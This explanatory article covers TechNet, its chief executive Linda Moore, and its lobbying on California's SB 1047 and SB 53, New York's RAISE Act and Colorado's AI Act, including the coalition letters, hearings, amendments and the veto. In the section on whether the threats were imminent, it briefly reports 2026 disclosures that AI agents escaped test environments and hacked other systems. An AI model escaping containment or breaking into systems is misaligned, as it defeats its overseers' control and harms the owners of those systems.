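# Linda Moore and TechNet's lobbying on SB 1047 and other state AI bills

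## Who is Linda Moore, and what does TechNet do?

Linda Moore is the president and chief executive of TechNet, a non-profit American trade association. Its members are technology companies, which pay it to represent their shared interests, and it lobbies in Washington and all 50 state capitals. TechNet opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, and Moore argues for one federal AI law instead of differing state laws.

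Moore spent about thirty years in Democratic politics before she moved into technology policy. She was born in Texas in 1961, worked on a US Senate campaign while studying English at the University of Texas at Austin, and moved to Washington after graduating in 1984. *President and CEO*, an older official biography from TechNet, describes her background as "moderate Democratic politics". She was field director of the Democratic Leadership Council, a centrist group that backed Bill Clinton in 1992, then deputy political director in Clinton's White House, and later senior adviser to Senator Evan Bayh of Indiana. According to her current TechNet biography, *Linda Moore*, she has worked on five presidential campaigns. In 2004 she was political director for John Edwards, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, and in 2008 she advised Hillary Clinton's campaign.

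TechNet hired Moore in February 2014 after a search of nearly a year. Her predecessor, Rey Ramsey, had more of a business and technology background, and the Benton Institute's press summary, *Linda Moore to head TechNet*, called the choice of a political veteran a major shift in strategy. In a 2021 interview with Technical.ly, a technology news site, Moore recalled that her sister had pointed out her lack of technical knowledge, and she described the job as a blend of policy, politics and communications. She also said it was natural for people to examine how to regulate an industry that had grown so close to consumers, and said of those examinations, "I welcome them all." State legislatures had not yet taken up AI safety in earnest, but her comments fit her later public position. She accepts regulation in general and objects to particular bills.

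### Members and money

The venture capitalist John Doerr founded TechNet in 1997 with Jim Barksdale, then head of Netscape, and John Chambers, then head of Cisco, according to the IT History Society. TechNet now has more than 100 member companies, which together employ over five million people. In July 2023 Axios listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Snap among its members.

Specialist AI developers have joined TechNet since the chatbot boom began. TechNet's *Member Announcements* list OpenAI and the data company Scale AI, and then Anthropic, as joining before October 2024. Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, joined that month. Liquid AI followed, and then Runway, which develops AI video tools, joined as TechNet passed 100 members. The announcements record only arrivals, so a company that had quietly left would still appear in them.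 The membership includes several of the companies that bills on the most advanced models would regulate directly, along with members less closely tied to AI, such as the exercise app Strava and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests.

Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) explained that growing firms join such groups for support and to fight off bills they dislike. TechNet can also help companies in court. In October 2026, it and three other trade groups asked a federal appeals court to rehear Anthropic's case against the US Department of War, and in November it joined a brief in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

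Senior figures from member companies sit on TechNet's Executive Council. In June 2026 TechNet named Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, as its chair, and Apple's general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, joined in November. TechNet calls the positions it lobbies for "member-endorsed", but it does not explain on its membership page how members endorse them or what happens when members disagree. Its opposition to a bill is therefore weak evidence of what any single member thinks of it.

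TechNet is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, so it pays no income tax on its dues and can lobby far more freely than a charity. Intellispect, which compiles tax filings, puts its 2023 revenue at $13.7 million and its expenses at $12.4 million. The *TechNet* entry in the directory Association Insight lists 2024 revenue of $15.8 million, about 15 percent more, with membership as one source.

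How much of this TechNet spends on lobbying is harder to establish. Congress.wiki, a site that collates federal disclosures, shows four reports totalling $240,000, all from one outside firm, AVOQ. The figure leaves out TechNet's own lobbyists, so the federal total must be higher. The larger AI companies also lobby for themselves and spend far more. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic $3.1 million. Each state government keeps its own register. The Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *TechNet* entry, for example, names Moore as chief executive, lists the staff lobbyists and their authorisation dates, and itemises the bills on which they lobbied. Anyone wanting a national figure would have to add up dozens of registers, which do not all collect the same information.

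### Lobbying in fifty states

Moore set up TechNet's 50-state programme, the part of the organisation that matters most for state AI bills. According to TechNet's *State Policy Agenda*, eight regional executive directors and one deputy work under a senior vice-president from Austin, Boston, Chicago, Denver, Harrisburg, Olympia, Sacramento and Tallahassee. In states it considers a high priority, TechNet also hires independent contract lobbyists with local connections. The team works from written principles. TechNet (2025) organised the 2026 edition under eleven headings, with artificial intelligence second, after privacy and security.

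TechNet's staff track new bills, find out who supports and opposes them, and send members a weekly report. Each regional director holds policy committee meetings where members discuss strategy. TechNet then lobbies lawmakers through private meetings, letters, testimony at hearings, small roundtables with a single legislator, and annual lobby days when company representatives visit a state capitol with TechNet staff, according to its *Benefits of Membership*. At its State Policy Conference in Orlando in November 2025, nearly 120 company representatives spent several days with 22 policymakers.

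TechNet also runs federal and state political action committees, through which American organisations give money to candidates, and holds fundraising events for legislators. It sends newsletters, including a monthly one on the benefits of AI, to more than 15,000 state officials and their staff.

TechNet reports that in 2025 its state team "engaged on" 808 bills and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. Moore's official biography gives the same figure as an "87 percent success rate". Taken literally, that means about 703 wins and 105 losses. TechNet does not define success beyond saying that its position prevailed, and it does not list the bills, explain what counts as engagement, or describe how it scores a bill that passes after amendment.

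Those gaps matter because most bills in American legislatures die whether or not anyone lobbies against them. If a dead bill counts as a win for an organisation that opposed it, TechNet could score highly with very little influence. The success rate is a poor measure of that influence, though it is a fair indication of how much TechNet does. An earlier version of TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* gave the same 87 percent for 2024, on 775 bills. The figure also covers taxation, self-driving cars, the repair of digital devices and many other subjects, and TechNet publishes no separate rate for AI.

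### The AI for America campaign

Besides lobbying legislators, TechNet has tried to change how the public and policymakers think about AI. On 24 July 2023 it announced AI for America, a $25 million public affairs campaign, which Moore launched on the television programme *Morning Joe*. The next day it held an event in a Senate office building with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and speakers from Google DeepMind, Nasdaq and other companies.

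Moore's reason was that "too much of the conversation recently has been focused on hypotheticals" when it should deal with how people already use AI. Her examples of safe, long-standing uses were navigation, internet search, spell checking, robot vacuum cleaners and music recommendations, and she also cited weather prediction, defence against cyberattacks and the early detection of cancer. In the same announcement she called for "common-sense regulatory safeguards". Axios, which reported the story first, gave a more political explanation, that the industry needed to persuade people that AI "isn't all scary" if it was to ward off burdensome legislation. The timing supports that explanation, since leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the week before and Senate leaders were drafting a legislative framework.

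The first advertisements appeared in Washington in December 2023, on television and online. Moore repeated the complaint about hypotheticals, but this time TechNet also quoted her as saying that "recognizing and addressing the genuine risks associated with AI is crucial". She did not name the risks. TechNet had published a federal policy framework that October. TechNet's summary of it mentions consumers' personal information, unintended bias and the retraining of workers, but not the large-scale disasters, such as attacks on infrastructure, that bills like SB 1047 were meant to prevent.

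Early in 2024 TechNet expanded the campaign to the states, placing a new advertisement, "This is AI", on cable television and digital platforms in California, Colorado, Florida and New York as well as Washington. Moore said TechNet had chosen markets in "states that are currently considering AI legislation" to reach policymakers and their constituents and address AI's risks "without stifling innovation". She added that a federal framework remained the best path. Three of those four states, California, Colorado and New York, later passed the state AI laws that TechNet has contested most. TechNet reported that its first advertisement had beaten industry benchmarks for engagement, but engagement measures attention and is little evidence that voters or legislators changed their minds.

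The $25 million is an announced budget, and it may have been spread over many years. It is almost twice TechNet's entire revenue for 2023, and not far short of its revenue for 2023 and 2024 combined. TechNet said that it was funding the campaign itself, but it did not give a period for the spending in any of these three announcements. It gave a size for only one purchase, the first advertising campaign, which it put at "six figures". The campaign was still part of TechNet's presentations to state legislators in October 2025.

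### Terms and positions

The most disputed bills regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rather than the spell checkers and robot vacuums that Moore cites. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several bills instead use the amount of computation that went into training the model. Both SB 1047 and SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 elementary calculations, which only a very expensive training run reaches. Moore's examples show that many kinds of AI are useful and safe, but they don't settle whether the largest models need their own rules. Colorado's AI Act instead regulates systems of any size that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending.

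Federal preemption is the rule that a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. Congress can bar states from a field altogether, or it can set a minimum standard and let states go further, and much of the argument over a national AI law is about which of these it would do. A moratorium would stop states from passing or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed period, even if Congress had put nothing in their place. The industry wants to end what it calls a "patchwork", in which a company faces different duties in different states. When TechNet's executives met members of Congress in March 2026, according to TechNet, they discussed a framework that would include preemption and still leave states a role in protecting consumers.

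Besides supporting or opposing a bill, a lobby group in California can register as "oppose unless amended", which means it will fight the bill unless the bill's author makes the changes it specifies. If the author makes them, the group normally withdraws its opposition and becomes neutral, which is not an endorsement. TechNet's regional director, Renzo Soto, told New Mexico legislators in his slides, TechNet's *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, that the group was "ultimately neutral" on HB 149, Texas's 2025 AI law, while still asking for clearer wording. It is unknown whether TechNet counted that bill in its 87 percent.

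### Who is speaking

Moore rarely argues the details of a state bill. Her comments appear mostly in press statements, interviews and opinion articles, and they tend to be general. In March 2026, for instance, TechNet quoted her on the "growing recognition that a federal framework is essential". Such statements are good evidence of the public case TechNet wants to make and of the positions Moore is willing to endorse.

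Moore's staff provide the detail of TechNet's positions. Soto's slides covered laws in Texas, Utah, Nebraska and Colorado, and set out TechNet's view that comprehensive privacy laws should come before AI regulation. Testimony and letters from regional directors show which clauses TechNet wanted to change. These materials commit TechNet to positions, and Moore is responsible for the organisation, but it would be wrong to quote the wording as hers.

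Documents that TechNet signed along with others are even weaker evidence of its own reasoning. In California these are usually coalition letters drafted by the state Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). In Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet among its 25 names, along with Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A signature shows that TechNet accepted the overall position, but not that it wrote the arguments or would have put each of them the same way in its own letter.

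## Why did TechNet oppose SB 1047, and how did the bill's supporters answer?

TechNet made its case against SB 1047 almost entirely through CalChamber's coalition letters. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it repeatedly until the end of August. Several of the coalition's objections applied much more to an early version of the bill than to the one that passed.

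### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were models trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data). For those, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

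The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it by acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that most other state efforts dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discrimination, while SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies develop them.

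Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General.

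Under the June version of SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The percentages appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, and the March version of the bill had the same ones. Legislators revised the enforcement provisions again before the final votes, so these figures may not apply to the bill that reached the governor.

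Compliance would have cost much less than a penalty. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, said at the June hearing that safety testing cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That is a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

### The letters and the hearing

The first letter went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. It lists eight organisations, and Dylan Hoffman signed it for TechNet. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, also signed the letter and published it. Hoffman was TechNet's executive director for California, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He also signed the second letter, dated 8 May, which the software industry group SIIA (2024) published.

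The third document, CalChamber's two-page *Floor Alert* of 23 August, urged legislators to vote no. It identifies its backers only by their logos, so its text does not confirm that TechNet was among them. The last letter, CalChamber (2024), asked Governor Gavin Newsom on 6 September to veto the bill. TechNet is one of the 14 organisations it names, this time without an individual signatory.

TechNet gave one line of testimony at the June hearing, where each side had two main witnesses and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. The opposition's main witnesses were Ronak Daylami, the CalChamber lobbyist who wrote the letters, and a speaker from a San Diego weather-forecasting company. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records Hoffman saying that TechNet was "respectfully opposed". BSA and California Life Sciences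 told the committee that they were opposed unless the bill was amended, but TechNet did not attach that condition.

Moore herself made no known statement on SB 1047. The heads of two allied groups, Jennifer Barrera of CalChamber and Ahmad Thomas of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), commented in their own names after the veto. TechNet's members were divided on the bill. The law firm Crowell's summary, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, lists Meta and OpenAI among the opponents and Anthropic, which had joined TechNet by October 2024, among the supporters.

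### Certifying a model before training it

The March version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", that is, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The coalition called the requirement a "catch-22". Developers have to train a model to test it, but as the coalition read the bill, they could not start training until they had ruled out the danger, so nobody could train a frontier model.

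Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the coalition had misread the bill. In their April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), they pointed out that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could give the assurance. If it couldn't, which the staff expected to be the usual case, it could still train the model under safeguards. The staff were right about the bill's basic structure. But the same version also barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured that risk before the model existed.

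Amendments at the end of April replaced the determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". In its May letter, the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", since a developer without the exemption faced the same duties as before. That was a reasonable complaint about the burden, but it undercut the catch-22 argument by assuming that a developer could train a model without the exemption.

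In June the Assembly committee's staff accepted the point about timing and quoted CalChamber's catch-22 passage to explain the problem. The committee then removed the exemption. This resolved the contradiction, but not in the way the industry would have chosen. Every developer of a covered model, even one confident that its model was harmless, would now have to write a safety plan before training and assess the model afterwards.

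The coalition had also objected that developers would have to certify their models under penalty of perjury. Later amendments replaced that requirement with an ordinary statement of compliance, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. In its floor alert, CalChamber acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training but argued that most of its core concerns remained.

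### Liability for other people's misuse

Wiener told the June hearing that the "fundamental objection really boils down to the liability piece". He did not believe that the large AI companies found the testing impossible, because they had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to carry out safety tests of the kind the bill required.

The coalition objected that developers would be held responsible for harm that other people did with their models. Under the March version of the bill, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. The coalition wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. Its September letter compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" for the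 result.

Wiener replied that he had rejected strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it acted reasonably. He had also rejected a licensing requirement and private lawsuits under the bill. Only the Attorney General could bring a case, which Wiener argued was far narrower than existing tort law, under which an injured person can already try to sue over a model of any size. But when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not. SB 1047 would therefore have increased developers' legal exposure, even if only slightly.

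The engine comparison does not fit the final text. The bill required "reasonable care" and covered harms only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled them. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The coalition told Newsom that critical harms still included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparably grave.

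The coalition's objection about fine-tuning was stronger. In the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else had put 3 × 10^25 operations into it, nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold. The Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. They cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. A leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's original training was 13 trillion tokens. By those numbers, fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training used. The committee's remedy was to let regulators revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, but the final bill kept it at 3 × 10^25 until then, so the amendments only partly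 met the objection.

### Open-source models and the shutdown duty

Developers of open-source models publish them for anyone to download and alter. In the March version of the bill, the shutdown duty applied to every copy and derivative of a covered model, on any computer, but a developer cannot shut down a model that other people have already downloaded. The coalition was right that this duty would have made it nearly impossible to release the largest models openly.

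The Assembly committee narrowed the shutdown duty in June, and the final text confined it to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. In August Wiener wrote to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress who had criticised the bill. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) states that developers no longer have to be able to shut down a model once they have open-sourced it. The coalition still listed "kill switch" requirements among its main objections in August and September, without mentioning the limit. At the June hearing, Daylami had acknowledged that the amendments clarified the scope of the duty, but raised the narrower worry that a developer might have to shut down harmless uses of a model along with dangerous ones.

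The coalition had also warned that incident reporting would make developers of open models monitor everything others did with them. The final bill required developers to report incidents involving the covered model or derivatives they controlled, and an event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

These changes did not settle whether companies would still publish their largest models. A developer would have had to test a model before releasing it and could have faced a lawsuit over what followed. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, thought it fair to expect testing before release. The coalition predicted that the liability would end open releases of large models, but that prediction can't be checked because the bill never took effect.

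### Checks on cloud customers

SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, defined as those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take nearly twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The June version required the operator to record a customer's identity and business purpose when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut down the resources being used for the training.

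The coalition called these duties intrusive and predicted that customers would move to cloud providers outside the United States. Wiener answered that a provider should at least know who was buying computing power on that scale. Legislators never removed the duties, so the objection still applied to the bill that passed.

The March version of the bill would have required operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. By June, that had changed in one important word, to whether the customer intended to *train* one. The coalition kept quoting "deploy" in its August and September documents, more than two months after the Assembly committee's version had dropped it.

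### Computing power, cost and smaller companies

In March the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. The coalition argued that nobody could tell what the second category meant. It also argued that size was a poor guide to danger, so the bill would burden large models developed responsibly and miss small ones developed with malicious intent. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff agreed that the definition lacked clarity.

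Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a reason to start testing. He argued that a model's performance rises predictably, on average, with the computing power used to train it, and that the largest models at the time had used only about 10^25 operations. A model above the threshold would therefore be well beyond what developers had already tested. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting requirements.

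Legislators then removed the performance category and added the $100 million minimum. This made the definition clearer but strengthened the complaint that it was too narrow, because the minimum would rise with inflation even if training became cheaper. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of a critical harm and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless. They also noted that the European Union had set its threshold at 10^25. Their solution was to let regulators update the computing threshold, though only the legislature could lower the dollar figure.

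In September the coalition criticised the bill for relying on computing power and cost "rather than capability". But it had earlier attacked the performance test in the March version, the closest the bill ever came to a test of capability, as too uncertain to apply.

The coalition also argued that the bill would harm both large developers and the start-ups that build on their models, and that companies would leave the state. The weather-forecasting witness conceded that the bill would not cover his company's own model, but he feared losing access to the larger models that small firms depend on. That effect is plausible, and the $100 million threshold does not rule it out. The argument that companies would leave was weaker because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so moving to another state would not have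 avoided it.

### Were the threats imminent?

The coalition wrote in its veto request that the threats behind SB 1047 "in no way appear to be imminent", and described the bill as regulating a technology that did not yet exist. Supporters agreed with much of the second point. Wiener told the June hearing that, as far as anyone knew, no existing model met the threshold. Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, said current models did not pose these risks "but the next generation may".

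Supporters argued that legislators should act before the harm occurred. Wiener cited data privacy and social media as fields where they had waited too long. In his letter to Lofgren, he also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Other experts may have disagreed with this forecast, but it was public a month before the coalition told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent at all.

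Later events count against the coalition's claim in cases where models act on their own. In 2026, about two years after the veto request, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. SB 1047 counted as safety incidents both a covered model acting other than at a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on it, so developers might well have had to report such escapes to the Attorney General.

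The coalition made one claim about all of these threats, including the mass-casualty harms named in the bill, but the disclosures contradict it only for the loss of control over agents. An agent that breaks into another computer system has not killed anyone or caused $500 million in damage, and its escape is not evidence that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

### The votes and the veto

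The bill passed the legislature by wide margins despite the coalition's opposition. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom praised the bill's goals but criticised it for lacking an empirical analysis of AI systems, according to Crowell. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system was involved. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI that is used in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. This is close to the coalition's complaint, first made in March, that SB 1047 regulated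 the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

Newsom and the coalition disagreed about who should regulate AI, though less than it appears. The coalition had described AI safety as a global issue that called for federal solutions, while he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". But the coalition had also told him that it would support a California executive order or a different bill the following year.

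Senator Wiener's office called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible guardrails.

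The overlap between the letters and the veto message does not prove that the letters persuaded Newsom, because others gave him similar reasons. Lofgren had argued that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue, a position she repeated in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist whom Newsom chose to lead a task force on new guardrails, had publicly opposed the bill. SIIA thanked him for considering its concerns, but it was referring to its own veto letter, and such thanks are routine. Newsom had also shown some sympathy for the industry's view before the veto request reached him. To make its case, the coalition quoted his warning, at a Berkeley event earlier that year, that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it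 over-regulated.

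## What did TechNet seek in the state bills that followed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues how California should regulate frontier models. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose how they manage the most serious risks and that outsiders check those disclosures. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, and this time TechNet asked for changes instead of opposing the bill outright.

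### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

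Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. Like the large developers, they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get special protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

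SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It also contains no shutdown duty, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, states that the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. The industry had fought the shutdown and liability provisions of SB 1047 hardest.

### What the coalition won and what it still wanted

TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA registered as "oppose unless amended". Their first long letter, dated 12 July, appears in the July edition of the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Among other things, they asked legislators to merge overlapping definitions, let developers use their existing model cards as transparency reports, and stop the Attorney General from redefining who the bill covered. They also objected to publishing security measures in detail, which they compared to a bank putting the locations of its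 cameras online.

Legislators met many of these requests by September. They let model cards count, merged the definitions and replaced the Attorney General's power with annual advice from the Department of Technology. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and let developers report on risks from internal use confidentially instead of publishing the assessments. The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but Wiener had also negotiated with the governor's administration and others, so it is unclear whether TechNet's letters caused them.

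Two of the largest cuts were to provisions that the committee had added after the July letter. Legislators dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. The committee had also set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger, and legislators cut the maximum for any violation to $1 million.

The July amendments had capped the penalty for a minor, unknowing violation at $10,000 and given first offenders 30 days to correct it. The September version simplified the penalties but dropped both protections, allowing fines of up to $1 million depending on the severity of the violation. In their next letter, the three groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and they asked for a grace period of at least 60 days. They overstated the likely penalty but had a reasonable case for a grace period.

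They made four other main requests in that letter:

- **Risk instead of size.** The law should cover frontier models according to the danger they pose, whatever the developer's revenue.
- **Modified models.** A developer's duties should not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially changed.
- **Confidential information.** Developers should not have to disclose trade secrets or security details at all, so they would have no redactions to justify.
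- **Whistleblowers.** AI companies should remain under California's general whistleblower law, without special rules for one industry.

TechNet's request on modified models repeated a complaint about SB 1047, but the stakes were lower because a developer would mainly face uncertainty about what to report, rather than a possible lawsuit over someone else's changes. SB 53 excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but that exclusion does not settle who must report on a heavily modified copy.

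The objection about confidentiality was weaker. The groups criticised the requirement that developers send quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, but the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule. It also exempted the summaries from public records requests and limited which officials could see them. Developers could redact trade secrets from published documents if they explained the redactions in general terms and kept the originals for five years.

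The groups argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers who reported illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. The governor's working group had already pointed out that a company could do something plainly dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. An employee who reported it might then have no protection. SB 53 protects such employees, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risks.

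TechNet spoke only briefly at the September hearing. Robert Boykin, its executive director for California and the Southwest, aligned himself with CalChamber and thanked Wiener for his work, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it that autumn without the 60-day grace period or the wider coverage that the three groups had sought.

### Anthropic's case for the bill

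Anthropic, a TechNet member, supported SB 53 while TechNet was asking for amendments. Anthropic agreed with TechNet that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also saw SB 53 as an improvement on SB 1047 because SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and several rivals did so in some form, but all of them did so voluntarily. Its main argument was that competition might lead a company to cut back on safety work or disclosure as models became more powerful, and that a legal duty would stop any large developer from gaining an advantage that way. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since the law would place little extra burden on it and hold its competitors to similar practices. The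 argument is still sound, and the three groups did not answer it in the parts of their letter that the committee reprinted.

### Would wider coverage have hurt start-ups?

In 2024, TechNet and its allies warned that SB 1047 would harm start-ups. A year later, they complained that SB 53 required too little of small developers. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier warning was largely about companies that build on other firms' models, and few of those companies will ever train a frontier model.

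The governor's working group supported the three groups' objection to a revenue threshold. It cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. But the three groups were wrong that SB 53 covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. The bill also covered smaller developers, with lighter duties.

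Removing the revenue threshold would still have put the full duties on any young company that trained a frontier model. Wiener told the September hearing that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The groups proposed no allowance for such a company. They also did not explain how the state should measure a model's risk, beyond suggesting in July that the law could anticipate future national or international benchmarks.

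TechNet's larger members also had a commercial reason to want smaller rivals held to the same rules. In July the groups had warned legislators against "granting competitive advantages". The commercial motive makes it harder to see the request as purely a safety proposal, though their argument about risk could still be right.

### New York's RAISE Act

No letter, memo or testimony from TechNet on the RAISE Act has come to light. TechNet was not among the nine signatories of the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a joint letter to legislators in May 2025.

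The version New York's legislature passed was stricter than SB 53. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group unconnected with TechNet, welcomed it as largely aligned with California's law.

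Before Hochul signed the bill, parents who supported it complained to her of "Big Tech's deep-pocketed opposition" in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of the large technology companies. They compared this opposition to the industry's long resistance to rules on social media. The letter shows how supporters saw the lobbying, but it is not evidence of anything TechNet did.

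### Colorado's law on decisions about people

Colorado's 2024 AI Act raised different objections from frontier-model laws, which apply to a handful of developers and try to prevent rare disasters. Colorado's law would have applied to employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals and dealt with a common harm, unfair discrimination. Bloomberg's Mekelburg reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that it would have required notices about the use of AI, and bias assessments and monitoring by both developers and the organisations using their tools. Much of the dispute was therefore about which decisions the law covered, who was responsible for them, and what it added to existing bans on discrimination.

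Colorado had regulated high-risk applications of AI, the approach the California coalition had said it preferred during the fight over SB 1047, but TechNet still objected to much of the law. Those positions are compatible, but agreement on what to regulate evidently left much else in dispute.

TechNet wrote to the sponsors of Colorado's SB24-205 in April and May 2024. After the bill passed, TechNet and 15 other organisations, including hospital and financial groups, sent a letter to Governor Jared Polis (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). They complained that legislators had rushed the bill through in under four weeks. A similar bill in Connecticut had failed, which left Colorado on its own. They also argued that employment and discrimination laws already protected people whether or not a company used AI. They asked for a task force to revise the law before it took effect.

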